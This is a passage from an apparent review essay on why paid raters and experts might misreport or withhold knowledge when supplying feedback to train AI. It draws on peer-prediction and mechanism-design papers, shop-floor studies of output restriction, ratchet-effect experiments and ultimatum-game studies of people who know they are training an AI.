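$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of qualities, *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ is larger when those comparisons leave out some of the things the model might do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. The guarantee on the model's quality has two parts. One improves with more raters. The other gets worse with more raters unless each also does more work, so that doubling the number of raters means quadrupling the comparisons each one makes to keep that part the same.

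The added assumption is strong. It implies that the developer in the two-rater example could produce an answer that is both very detailed and very plain, which would leave the raters nothing to disagree about. Real disagreements are often about trade-offs like the one between detail and plainness. The method also needs enough comparisons from each rater to estimate that person's weights, and large crowds working in short sessions may not supply them.

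### Weights for accuracy and charges for influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give more weight to raters whose past reports were more accurate. Each week, raters report the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer releases the updated model, learns from customers which answer was in fact better, and reduces each rater's weight in proportion to their squared error. If a rater believes that the first answer has an 80% chance of being better, they can expect an average squared error of 0.16 from honestly reporting 0.8 and 0.20 from exaggerating to 1, so they would expect to lose influence faster by exaggerating.

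In Hao and Duan's model, this means raters do best by reporting honestly, and the combined forecast gradually becomes about as good as the best single rater's. Simulations with invented raters gave the same result. Surprisingly, the median does badly. Hao and Duan assume that raters want weight for its own sake, and under the median rule only the rater whose report lands in the middle has any. All raters therefore try to guess where the middle will be, and their reports converge on a point that may have nothing to do with what they believe. Whether the median encourages honesty thus depends on what raters want.

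A rater with a stake probably wants influence in order to use it. The rater could answer honestly about recipes and spreadsheets for months, then use the accumulated weight on a few questions about a favoured political cause. In the last week of a project, the rater would have no future weight to protect. The scheme also needs a verdict from customers, who can tell whether a summary was useful but may never find out that a medical explanation was wrong.

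Another approach is to charge people for their influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals, that share one model and each tell the provider what they want from it. They prove that without charges a group can almost always gain by misreporting, for example by understating how much it likes its least favourite answers. To remove this incentive, they adapt an auction rule in which each participant pays for the loss its participation causes the others.

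In the example of the balanced and technical answers, the balanced answer wins if the rater who likes detail is honest. The other rater would have chosen it anyway, so the first rater pays nothing and keeps a value of 0.5. If the first rater lies, the technical answer wins, which lowers the second rater's value by 0.5. The first rater must pay that amount, which leaves 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so they no longer gain by lying. When both raters are honest, the second still pays 0.25, because without them the first would have had the technical answer, which the first values at 0.25 more.

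Sun and colleagues tested the charges on versions of Llama 2 with two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humour. A group that exaggerated got more of what it wanted, but its charge rose by more than the benefit.

Charges are better suited to customers who commission a model than to contractors who work on one. A contractor who must pay for influence would probably refuse the job. Computing exact charges also requires retraining the model without each participant in turn. This is expensive for ten hospitals and infeasible for 30,000 contractors, although Sun and colleagues suggest cheaper approximations.

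### Paying raters when nobody knows the right answer

The remaining methods pay raters for individual reports. The obvious method, paying two raters whenever they agree, fails if one verdict is much more common than the other. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) explains why and proposes peer prediction, which pays raters by comparing their reports with other people's but does not simply reward a match.

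Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are reliable. Raters get a good impression of 85% of the reliable answers and 45% of the unreliable ones. A rater who gets a bad impression of an answer knows that the next rater still has a 54% chance of getting a good impression. If the firm pays raters when their reports match, the first rater should report "good".

Miller and colleagues instead turn each report into a forecast of what another rater will say, and pay according to the forecast's accuracy. In this example, a report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the other rater has a 54% chance of reporting "good", and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71%. The rater with the bad impression believes the chance is 54%, so wants the firm to use that forecast. Under one standard formula, this rater earns −0.69 points on average for an honest report of "bad" and −0.75 for a false report of "good".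 The firm can add a fixed amount to make the payments positive.

The method requires the firm to know how often reliable and unreliable answers make a good impression, and the raters to share its beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models that judge one another, calls these shared beliefs unrealistic and proves that a large, diverse pool of participants can take their place. The method also rewards honesty only if the other raters are honest. If everyone reports "good" without looking, each earns −0.34 points in the example, more than the average of −0.63 for honest work.

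Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the firm's prior knowledge by asking each person what they think and how they expect others to answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of raters report that a medical answer contains an error, but the group's average prediction was 20%. Those who reported the error gain, even though they are a minority. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who has spotted the error will expect more people to report it than the rest of the group predicts.

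However, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that Prelec's guarantee needs a large number of people to answer each question, so a firm that buys three labels for each answer cannot use it. Dasgupta and Ghosh also observe that raters often have no opinion until they do the work, so a payment must give them a reason to look at the answer as well as to report honestly.

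Their solution uses the fact that each rater judges many answers. It pays two raters for agreeing about the same answer, then subtracts how often they would agree by chance, which the firm estimates from reports on different answers. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are good and a careful rater judges each correctly 90% of the time. The average scores are:

| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same answer | Agreement on different answers | Score |
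|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge carefully and honestly | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Both always report "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is honest, one always reports "good" | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| One is honest, one clicks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is honest, one reports the opposite | 0.18 | 0.38 | −0.20 |

If the firm paid for agreement alone, the raters who always report "good" would get a perfect score. Once it subtracts chance agreement, they earn nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour in their model pays better than careful, honest work. If care costs a rater $1.50 a label, as in the earlier example, the firm must pay at least $7.50 a point to make care worthwhile. A careful rater would still lose $7.50 on some labels through bad luck, so the firm would have to add a fixed fee or average the scores over many labels.

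Subtracting chance agreement this way works if the tasks are interchangeable, but comparisons between answers are not. Someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment on this pattern. If a rater prefers A to B, then any third answer, C, is more likely to beat B than A. The rater earns a bonus if a second rater prefers C to B and pays a penalty if a third rater prefers C to A. On data about tastes in sushi and music, honest reports earned more than false ones, even though the data did not fit the theory exactly.

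### Gold questions for preference data

A firm can avoid relying on other raters by mixing in gold questions, but preference data makes these harder to write because people may reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a firm that pays a basic wage plus a bonus if a rater does well enough on *n* gold questions. If raters took the same care whatever the test, the risk of a wrong decision about the bonus would shrink exponentially as *n* grew. But raters respond to a more reliable test by reducing their effort until they are only just likely to pass. The uncertainty about who passes therefore shrinks only in proportion to

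$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Going from 25 gold questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred.

They conclude from the model that a gold question should have a clear answer and look like the ordinary questions, since raters who spot it will answer only that question carefully. They find candidates by running an existing reward model over the data and picking the pairs it is most confident about. On most of the six datasets they tried, human raters had agreed with the reward model on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

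Gold questions would catch some strategic raters as well as careless ones. The lawyers in the rent example had to prefer a plainly wrong answer to a correct one, so that pair would make a good gold question. But gold questions don't help when two answers are close in quality, which is also when a biased rater can most easily pass for an honest one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models the same problem with raters who save effort when nobody checks, and it assumes no bad intentions.

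If the questions are chosen with an existing reward model that is confidently wrong about some point of law, a lawyer who knows better will fail the test.

### When the stake outweighs the fee

In the model behind peer prediction, raters get nothing from a report except the payment. A rater with an outside stake also gains or loses from what the report does to the model. Suppose that misreporting one label costs a rater an average of *m* in pay, that it has a probability *p* of changing the outcome, and that the change is worth *V* to the rater. If the rater cares only about money, misreporting pays when

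$$pV > m$$

In the score table, a rater who judges an answer carefully and then reports the opposite scores −0.20 instead of 0.20. At $7.50 a point, that costs $3. If the rater stands to lose $20,000 from the system's success, lying is worth more than it costs when it has more than about a 1 in 6,700 chance of preventing that loss. One of 30,000 contributors has far less influence than this, but a radiologist on a panel of three whose verdicts decide whether a hospital buys an AI system has far more. If one false verdict has a 1% chance of stopping the purchase, it is worth $200 to a radiologist with the same $20,000 at stake. To deter that lie, the firm would have to make it cost 67 times as much, and it would have to do this for every rater and every verdict because it doesn't know who has a reason to lie about which ones.

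Such a rater can also report honestly on ninety-five scans, collect the payments and misreport only the five that matter most.

The calculation gets worse when raters share a stake, because a peer who lies in the same way no longer exposes the lie. Let *s* be the share of possible peers who report the opposite of what they see. The average cost of lying falls from *m* to *m*(1 − 2*s*), so misreporting pays when

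$$pV > m(1 - 2s)$$

If 30% of peers lie, the cost of a false report falls from $3 to $1.20, and if 50% lie, it falls to zero. Above 50%, liars earn more than honest raters, so even a rater with no stake in the system has a reason to lie. The median fails at the same point because it follows the majority's reports.

Raters who share a bias can also outscore honest raters. Suppose a group of lawyers approves every answer that recommends hiring a lawyer and rejects every other answer, and that half of the answers contain the recommendation. The lawyers always agree about the same answer and agree about different answers half the time, so each scores 0.50, compared with the 0.20 that careful, honest judgement earned. The biased rule also takes only seconds to apply. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof that honesty pays best doesn't cover this case, because their model assumes that raters can base their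 agreement only on the quality of an answer. Lawyers with the same training and interests could settle on the rule without conspiring, and some might sincerely believe in it.

Paying raters for truthful answers also assumes that they have a settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have none and make up a preference when asked. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters without a firm opinion may be especially easy to sway if they have a stake in the outcome, and paying them for honesty cannot correct that.

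A firm could compare interested raters with people who have the same expertise but a different stake, such as retired lawyers or lawyers who advise tenants for free. If the comparison group's judgements are accurate, a rule that favours practising lawyers will stop earning the highest score. But such people may be scarce. A firm that compared experts with laypeople instead would penalise an expert for noticing an error that the laypeople missed.

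## Field studies of workers whose output could be used against them

Factory workers faced the ratchet effect long before economists modelled it. A machinist on piecework, which pays a set price for each part, could earn more by working faster, but the firm might then cut the price. Several researchers took factory jobs to see how workers responded. These workers weren't training an AI, and a foreman can count and measure drilled castings far more easily than anyone can check the judgement behind a rating.

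### Slow work under the stopwatch

Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who popularised timing workers with a stopwatch, claimed in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that for every overworked person, a hundred deliberately did much less than they could. He put most of this down to calculation. Workers who had sped up and then seen their pay per piece fall made sure their employer didn't find out how fast the job could be done. Taylor overheard a twelve-year-old golf caddy explaining to an eager beginner that caddies were paid by the hour, so they earned less if they hurried, and that the other boys would beat up anyone who went too fast.

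As a remedy, Taylor recommended keeping records of each worker's output, raising the pay of those who improved and dismissing those who fell short. He made a living selling such methods and gave no count to support the hundred-to-one ratio, so it's best read as a manager's impression.

Stanley Mathewson, who ran the chamber of commerce in Springfield, Ohio, collected better evidence by taking eleven jobs himself and enlisting six other workers to report on theirs. *Restriction of Output by Unorganized Workers* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1931) summarises his book, which describes 223 cases at 105 workplaces. Tyre builders at one plant had raised their earnings to $12 a day, and the firm responded by cutting the rate. They now knew that it would pay no more than $7 and were careful to stay below that. Construction workers slowed down as a job neared its end because they had no other job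 to go to. Some fast workers held back to protect slower colleagues, who might lose their jobs if the pace rose.

A few workers had found better ways to do a job and hid them from management. They used these methods to finish early, then wasted the time saved. Their employer lost knowledge as well as output, and a demonstrator or rubric writer can cause a similar loss. Workers also slowed down whenever someone came to time them, and some of the foremen the firm relied on for honest measurements taught them how to make the timings inaccurate. A data firm relies on reviewers in much the same way when it asks experienced contractors to check the work of newer ones, and those reviewers may also lose their income when the project ends.

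Mathewson also interviewed about 65 executives. Roughly two-thirds said they had once had the problem but had largely solved it, usually with a new bonus scheme, yet many of the 223 cases came from their plants. These managers could have watched the work at any time. AI developers often buy labels from contractors they never meet, so they are in a worse position to know whether they have a similar problem.

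The cases don't show how common it was for workers to restrict their output. Mathewson was looking for restriction and recorded only that, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that other workers put in long hours of unpaid overtime. Most of the workers who held back seemed to hate having to hide it.

### Eleven months at a drill

The sociologist Donald Roy measured output restriction while working as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. Neither the managers nor the other workers knew about the research. Roy's *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) reports that operators earned 85 cents an hour however little they produced, and more if their parts were worth more than that at the piece price.

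Roy's output fell into two clusters. On well-paid jobs it was usually worth between $1.25 and $1.34 an hour, because the operators kept to an unwritten limit of about $1.25. On badly paid jobs, where even hard work would earn little more than the guaranteed 85 cents an hour, they barely tried. Roy often produced only 35 to 54 cents' worth an hour and was still paid the 85 cents.

The ratchet effect can explain only the first cluster. In the second, workers had nothing to hide but saw no reward for the effort. An AI contractor paid by the hour may be in the same position on a dull project, even without worrying about being replaced.

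Roy estimated in two ways how much time the limit wasted. Short trials at full speed suggested that 20 of the jobs could have paid $2.01 an hour on average instead of $1.25, which would mean that 36% of the time spent on them was wasted. Roy also logged the time he spent idle on jobs where he reached the limit. This came to 17% between March and August 1945, and it rose from 11% in March to 26% in August as he became more skilled. The first figure is higher partly because it assumes that an operator could keep up the pace of a short trial all day. Both figures come from one man, though Roy judged himself about average for the shop.

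The operators told Roy openly that they held back because they feared a price cut. Jack Starkey, one of the best, said that if he turned in $1.50 worth of pump bodies an hour, the department that set prices would halve the price the next day. Roy pointed out that such talk doesn't prove that fear of a cut caused the restriction, and that only an experiment could settle it. Operators certainly had other motives too. Pendleton, Lupton and colleagues (2019) reviewed Roy's work in *Back to the Shop Floor* and found cases where operators treated the target as a game, worked fast for no financial reason or slowed down when it was safe to earn more. The review also covers Michael Burawoy, who took a job in the same shop about 30 years later and found workers still manipulating the pay system, and Tom Lupton, who found this in only one of two British factories.

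One dispute in Roy's diary shows how much an employer can miss while watching closely. For months, the operators who shared Starkey's machine made only two or three hinge bases an hour because they wanted a higher price per piece. A foreman sat behind one of them, Al McCann, for at least an hour and saw him working slowly but steadily. The price rose in two steps from 23 cents to 31. McCann told Roy that he could make a piece every 16 minutes, or just under four an hour. A few weeks later he gave up on getting another increase, sped up the machine and was soon finishing a day's work in six hours, at more than five pieces an hour. He had been working at little more than half his capacity, and had underestimated that capacity himself.

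The foreman could see that the work was slow and suspect that it could go faster, but a rubric can look finished even when the lawyer who wrote it has left out two important criteria. Workers who hold back may not slow down at all. Starkey threatened to work at full speed and turn out nothing but scrap if he didn't get a decent price. An inspector with a gauge would have rejected the parts, which may be why the operators restricted quantity and left quality alone. Raters who want to hold back have the opposite incentive if the firm counts their labels but can't easily check them. They can label as many items as before, or more, and put less effort into each. Roy's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how much knowledge AI feedback lacks.

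### Experiments on the ratchet effect

Experimenters can compare people who face a pay cut for good work with similar people who don't, which Roy couldn't do. In a laboratory study, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), some participants played firms and others played workers, whose ability the firms couldn't see. A worker chose high or low output, and the firm then chose how large a fee to charge that worker in the next period. Many able workers chose low output to avoid a larger fee.

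When the researchers added competition, workers almost stopped hiding their ability, whether the market favoured the workers or the firms. Theory would suggest this result when the market favours workers. It is less obvious when the market favours firms, but someone who pretends to be mediocre may end up with no job when workers outnumber jobs. Both kinds of competition probably affect AI contractors, who can often move between data firms but also face long queues of other applicants. Most therefore have little reason to hide their ability to protect next month's rate. Competition gives them much less protection against a system that has learned their skill.

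Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, had participants do real work for a piece rate over two periods. Some knew that the rate would stay the same, and their output served as a baseline. Others knew that the rate would fall in the second period if they produced too much in the first, and they held back substantially. When the rate cut depended on a whole group's output instead, restriction almost vanished, since each person preferred to earn as much as possible and leave the holding back to others. It returned when group members could talk before they started.

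These results support the argument that a contributor to a huge pool of feedback gains little by withholding. They also suggest that this depends on contributors being unable to talk to each other. Contractors who work alone on code-named projects resemble the group that couldn't talk, while a team of radiologists who have lunch together resembles the one that could. However, the experiment involved a cut in pay, and people might find it easier to agree to resist a machine that threatens their jobs.

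People who held back in the first period were also less productive later, probably because they had practised less. McCann's surprise at his own speed fits this. Experts who spend months giving a developer only passable answers might lose some of the skill they were holding back to protect.

Cardella and Depew also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In a field experiment by Charles Bellemare and Bruce Shearer, tree planters slowed down during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher piece rate afterwards. Hugh Macartney's analysis of school data found dips in student performance consistent with teachers trying to avoid harder targets. But Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck found little sign of the ratchet effect in farm tenancy contracts. Ananish Chaudhuri also found little in a laboratory game, perhaps because the participants who set the quotas rarely raised them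 after seeing good work.

Data labellers can be in nearly the same position as the tree planters. A data firm may run a pilot batch to decide how many minutes to pay for on each task, which gives labellers a reason to work slowly. That would raise the firm's costs, but it might not harm the pilot labels, since a slow labeller has time to be careful.

### Recording a machinist on tape

In the late 1940s, engineers at General Electric and elsewhere built machine tools that could repeat a job from a recorded demonstration. A machinist made one part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then played back the tape to make more. This method, called record-playback, is probably the closest historical parallel to training an AI on recorded work.

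Recording lost out to numerical control, in which a programmer works out the tool's path from a drawing. The US Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop numerical control. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that recording lost partly for political reasons. It left the machinist in charge of the tool's speed and the number of cuts, whereas numerical control moved those decisions to an office. Managers who had spent years fighting the kind of restriction that Roy observed had an obvious reason to prefer numerical control. A recording of someone working to an unwritten limit would have preserved the slow pace, unless an engineer noticed and corrected it.

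Others give more weight to engineering. J. Francis Reintjes, who later directed the MIT laboratory where the work took place, tells the story from the engineers' side in *Numerical Control* (1991). The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curves so complex that a machinist could hardly cut them by hand, so there was no good demonstration to record. A design change could also require a new recording, while a programmer could change the numbers. These points explain the Air Force's choice well, but they explain less well why recording made so little headway in ordinary workshops, which mostly made simpler parts. Noble's argument is more persuasive for those workshops.

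Few factories came to depend on the tapes, so the episode is better evidence about managers than about machinists. We don't know whether machinists would have made deliberately poor tapes. Where the work allows it, a developer that distrusts its demonstrators can likewise look for a method that needs fewer of them, such as training on tasks whose answers a program can check. But AI training combines the work of many people, so one slow or careless demonstrator matters less than one bad tape, which would have spoiled every copy made from it.

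### Training a human replacement

In October 2014, Disney told about 250 technology workers in Florida that they would lose their jobs. Many of them spent their last months training replacements whom an Indian outsourcing firm had brought in. One worker described the process to Julia Preston for her 2015 New York Times report, *Pink Slips at Disney*. For the first 30 days the replacements recorded what the worker did, for the next 30 they worked alongside, and for the last 30 they did the job themselves. To receive a severance bonus, the worker had to make sure the replacements were doing the job correctly.

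Cases like this show that people will train their replacements when enough money depends on it, but they provide much less evidence of how well people do it. The public record consists mainly of what former employees told reporters and politicians, and it includes no measurements of what the replacements had learned. Laid-off workers have a reason to say that the newcomers struggled, and the companies have a reason to deny it. Severance agreements can also forbid people to criticise their former employer, so the people who know most about a bad handover may be unable to discuss it.

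The terms of the payment probably matter as much as its size. A worker who is paid only for staying 90 days can explain the routine tasks and leave out the awkward exceptions. A payment that depends on the replacement's performance, as that employee understood the Disney bonus, gives the worker a reason to pass on the exceptions too. Such a payment resembles the completion bonus in Gans and Landry's model, with the advantage that the employer can watch the replacement at work before paying.

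An AI developer could copy this by holding back part of an expert's fee until the system has handled a set of new cases. The test would miss any problem those cases didn't cover, just as a handover that ends in January may miss a problem that arises only in the annual accounts. Unlike most AI systems in training, a human trainee can also ask about a confusing explanation while the expert is still there, and a vague answer to a direct question is harder to excuse as an oversight.

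### Learning from the best support agents

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. An AI assistant suggested replies while the agents chatted with customers. Its developer had trained it on past conversations between the company's agents and customers, using data on how each one turned out and whether the agent was a top performer, so that it would favour the kinds of replies the best agents gave.

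The company introduced the assistant gradually, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, and their messages became more like those of the top performers. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

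The people who supplied the most valuable examples therefore gained the least, and they received no extra pay for them. Some may have lost money, since bonuses depended partly on how an agent compared with colleagues who were now catching up. In the model by Cullen and colleagues, workers who foresee this hold back. These agents had no chance to hold back in the original training data, because those conversations took place before the assistant arrived. The study shows how much a system can learn from people who weren't guarding their knowledge, but not what they would have done if warned.

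The best agents' quality may have dropped because they accepted suggestions that were good enough but worse than what they would have written themselves. This is a simpler explanation than delayed withholding. Deliberately withholding a good answer would also have counted against an agent immediately, because a customer was waiting and the company tracked whether the problem was solved. Someone who writes rubrics or model answers for a system that doesn't yet exist faces no such immediate penalty.

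The best agents may teach the next version of the assistant less than they taught the first, even if they aren't trying to hold back. If they accept its suggestions instead of working out their own replies, their new conversations will mostly repeat what it can already produce. When the software changes and customers bring new problems, the assistant may have fewer good human answers to learn from.

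## Experiments with people who know they are training an AI

Unlike the support agents, some experiment participants know from the start that an AI will learn from what they do. Researchers choose these participants at random and don't mention AI training to the rest. Much of this work uses the ultimatum game, a bargaining exercise that economists have studied since 1982.

Two people have to split a sum of money, say $10. The proposer suggests a division, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept even $1, but people often refuse offers of less than about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that a low offer makes them angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer. The offers that someone refuses therefore give a rough measure of how much fairness is worth to them, and an experimenter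 can see whether this changes when an AI is learning from their answers.

### The price of a fairer machine

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited 217 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and analysed the choices of 213. Everyone played the responder for 24 rounds. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another participant. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted those of $3 or less as unfair. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. These participants also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about the training in every round. The other 103 were not told about any training.

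People who thought they were training an AI refused more of the unfair offers than the control group did, but the two groups treated fair offers alike. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference. The paper gives the refusal rates in charts, and its test statistics imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between individuals. At that size, a randomly chosen trainer would refuse more unfair offers than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

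Refusing an unfair offer cost participants very little. Their bonus was 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was picked. If all six offers came up equally often, someone who refused every unfair one gave up 5 cents on average. The bonus rate in the second session was 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would be worth 45 cents more to the participant if one of its rounds was picked. Even a purely selfish person might have thought it reasonable to give up 5 cents for that.

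Other experiments have found that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, as Treiman and colleagues acknowledge. A 5-cent sacrifice is therefore weak evidence that a translator would give up a week's pay to influence a translation system.

### When someone else will meet the AI

To test whether people trained the AI only to benefit themselves in their second session, the researchers ran a second experiment with about 335 participants. One group trained an AI that they would face themselves, another trained an AI that only other participants would face, and a third was a control group, as before. Both training groups refused more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between the two. They differed from the control group by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. This was nearly twice the difference in the first experiment, although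 the procedure had hardly changed, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The training groups also refused more offers of $4, which the researchers had classed as fair. An AI trained on these refusals would learn a stricter standard of fairness than the control group applied.

Participants who gave up money to train an AI that would make strangers better offers may have been acting generously, or they may have hoped that others were doing the same for them. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would meet the AI. The results were much the same. This makes both explanations less convincing, since participants had no stranger to help and no favour to expect in return. They may have been thinking of AI systems in general, or the mention of training may have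 made them think about how one ought to play.

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Victor Klockmann, Alicia von Schenk and Marie Claire Villeval, 2022) found that self-interest mattered more. Participants played the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say, and their choices trained an algorithm that later made decisions affecting future participants. Telling people about this led them to choose equal divisions more often when the algorithm's later choices could harm them personally, but had no significant effect when only future participants were at risk.

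The difference between the games may explain the disagreement. Refusing an insulting offer can be satisfying in itself, whatever an AI learns from it. Someone who shares money in a dictator game can't punish anybody, so concern for the people who will meet the algorithm has to outweigh the lost money on its own. Much of AI training is closer to the dictator game in this respect. For example, a lawyer who spends an extra hour on a rubric gives up time to benefit users they will never meet.

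In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2021), the same three economists also varied how much each person's choices affected the algorithm. Participants chose more selfishly when the training data came from more people and each person had less influence. Changes in incentives couldn't explain this, so the economists concluded that people felt less responsible for the result and used this as an excuse. Therefore, one contributor among thousands may feel less obliged to set a good example, though they also have almost nothing to gain by withholding knowledge.

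### A habit that outlasts the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit.

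The researchers also ran the experiment without the webcam picture, because people often behave better when they feel watched. Participants training the AI were still willing to give up money, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The picture is therefore unlikely to have caused the earlier result, although people who know that an AI will learn from their choices may feel watched anyway.

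Treiman and colleagues also invited participants back two or three days later and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session kept refusing unfair offers at the higher rate. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual after a first session of about five minutes. But participants may instead have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, which would be a less lasting change.

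The evidence that the change persisted is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. Kuznetsova notes in *Game theory as a way to control AI*, a translated news report, that the higher refusal rate persisted in two of the three experiments that included a follow-up. The results of the planned analyses also varied between experiments. The samples may have been too small to detect subtle effects reliably, and with so many tests, a few positive results could be due to chance.

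If the change lasts, a developer can't find out how people normally behave just by removing the notice about training. It would have to record their ordinary choices before showing them the notice, or recruit different people. A data firm that uses the same contractors across projects may have few left whose habits haven't been affected by earlier ones.

### Deliberate choice or quick reaction

It is unclear why participants refused more offers, as the researchers didn't ask about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that people might not have been thinking about future consequences at all. The experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject what seems unfair.

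*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this by changing what the AI learned. In earlier experiments, the AI had learned to make offers, so refusing a bad one could lead to better offers later. In three new experiments, it learned to respond to proposals that the participants, or other people, would make in a later session. Participants who wanted to make money for themselves should now have accepted every offer, because accepting an unfair one earned them money and taught the AI to accept such offers. For example, a participant whose AI had learned to accept $2 could later offer it $2 and keep $8.

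Participants refused unfair offers even though refusing could cost them money both times. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI. Their interpretation fits an earlier paper, *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, which attributes the urge to refuse to a quick emotional reaction and finds that people who tend to reflect are more likely to accept.

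Still, a person could decide after careful thought that an AI should stand up to unfair treatment, even from the person who trained it. They would then make the same choices as someone who was merely annoyed by the offers.

Feedback providers who want to protect their jobs by withholding knowledge have to work out how their answers will affect the system and how the system will affect their income. Participants in the ultimatum game either didn't reason this way or didn't act on it. But they had only a few minutes to think and a few cents at stake, while a radiologist may have months to think and an entire career at stake. The economic models probably overstate how much ordinary raters calculate, but they may be more accurate for experts who have thought about what the system will do to their work.

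### Whether the changed answers are worse

Suppose a firm wants an AI proposer that keeps as much money as possible. In this invented example, people normally accept 80% of offers of $3 out of $10 and every offer of an equal split. Offering $3 earns the AI $5.60 on average, while offering half earns it $5, so it should offer $3. Now suppose people who know they are training the AI accept only 60% of the $3 offers. Offering $3 then appears to earn only $4.20 on average, so the AI learns to split the money equally.

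The training data gave a false picture of how people behave, so when the AI later plays against people who behave normally, the firm earns 60 cents less per round than it could have. The people who face the AI earn $5 each instead of an average of $2.40. The two sides together also earn more, because nobody refuses an equal split and a refusal loses the whole $10.

Whether the extra refusals are errors depends on the developer's purpose, as it does when annotators disagree. The refusals mislead a developer who wants to predict people's behaviour, but they may reveal more than ordinary play does about how people think an AI should treat them. Someone who refuses an offer in order to influence an AI isn't necessarily misreporting, because a refusal is a choice and the person may sincerely believe that an AI should learn to expect it.

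People who behave unusually well can also produce poor training data. Lauren Treiman, the lead researcher, gave Government Technology the example of people who drive especially carefully because they are training a self-driving car. In a city like St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that has learned only perfect driving might be more dangerous. Similarly, a doctor who knows that an AI is learning from their notes may write what the textbook recommends and leave out the shortcuts that experienced colleagues take, so the system would learn less about how doctors work.

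Fairness is unusually easy to define in the ultimatum game. If people try to train an AI to allocate kidneys fairly, some will favour patients who have waited longest and others will favour the most urgent cases. Treiman and colleagues point out that people may train an AI on an idea of fairness that nobody else shares. Most participants in the game pushed the AI in the same direction, so their combined effect was easy to see. If raters push in opposite directions, their average might hardly change, even if each of them responds strongly to learning that they are training an AI.

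### Turning down $10

Nobody in these bargaining games stood to lose work to the AI. Cullen, Li and Li came closer in the randomised experiment that accompanies their model of withheld expertise. They recruited people with regular jobs who also earned money by answering surveys on Prolific. Developers are building AI systems that simulate survey respondents, so these people's answers could help train an AI to compete with them for survey work.

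The March 2026 draft reports an experiment with 971 participants. Half watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of what workers do, including their own survey responses. The other half watched a similar video that did not mention using such data for training. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data. Of those who had learned about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the control group, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. With about 485 people in each group, the margin of error on this 16-point difference is roughly 6 points. The informed group was also less willing to take future surveys at the existing pay rate.

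Refusing $10 is a much larger sacrifice than refusing 5 cents, but $10 is still less than half an hour's pay for the hourly workers in an earlier sample, who earned an average of $25.99 an hour in their main jobs.

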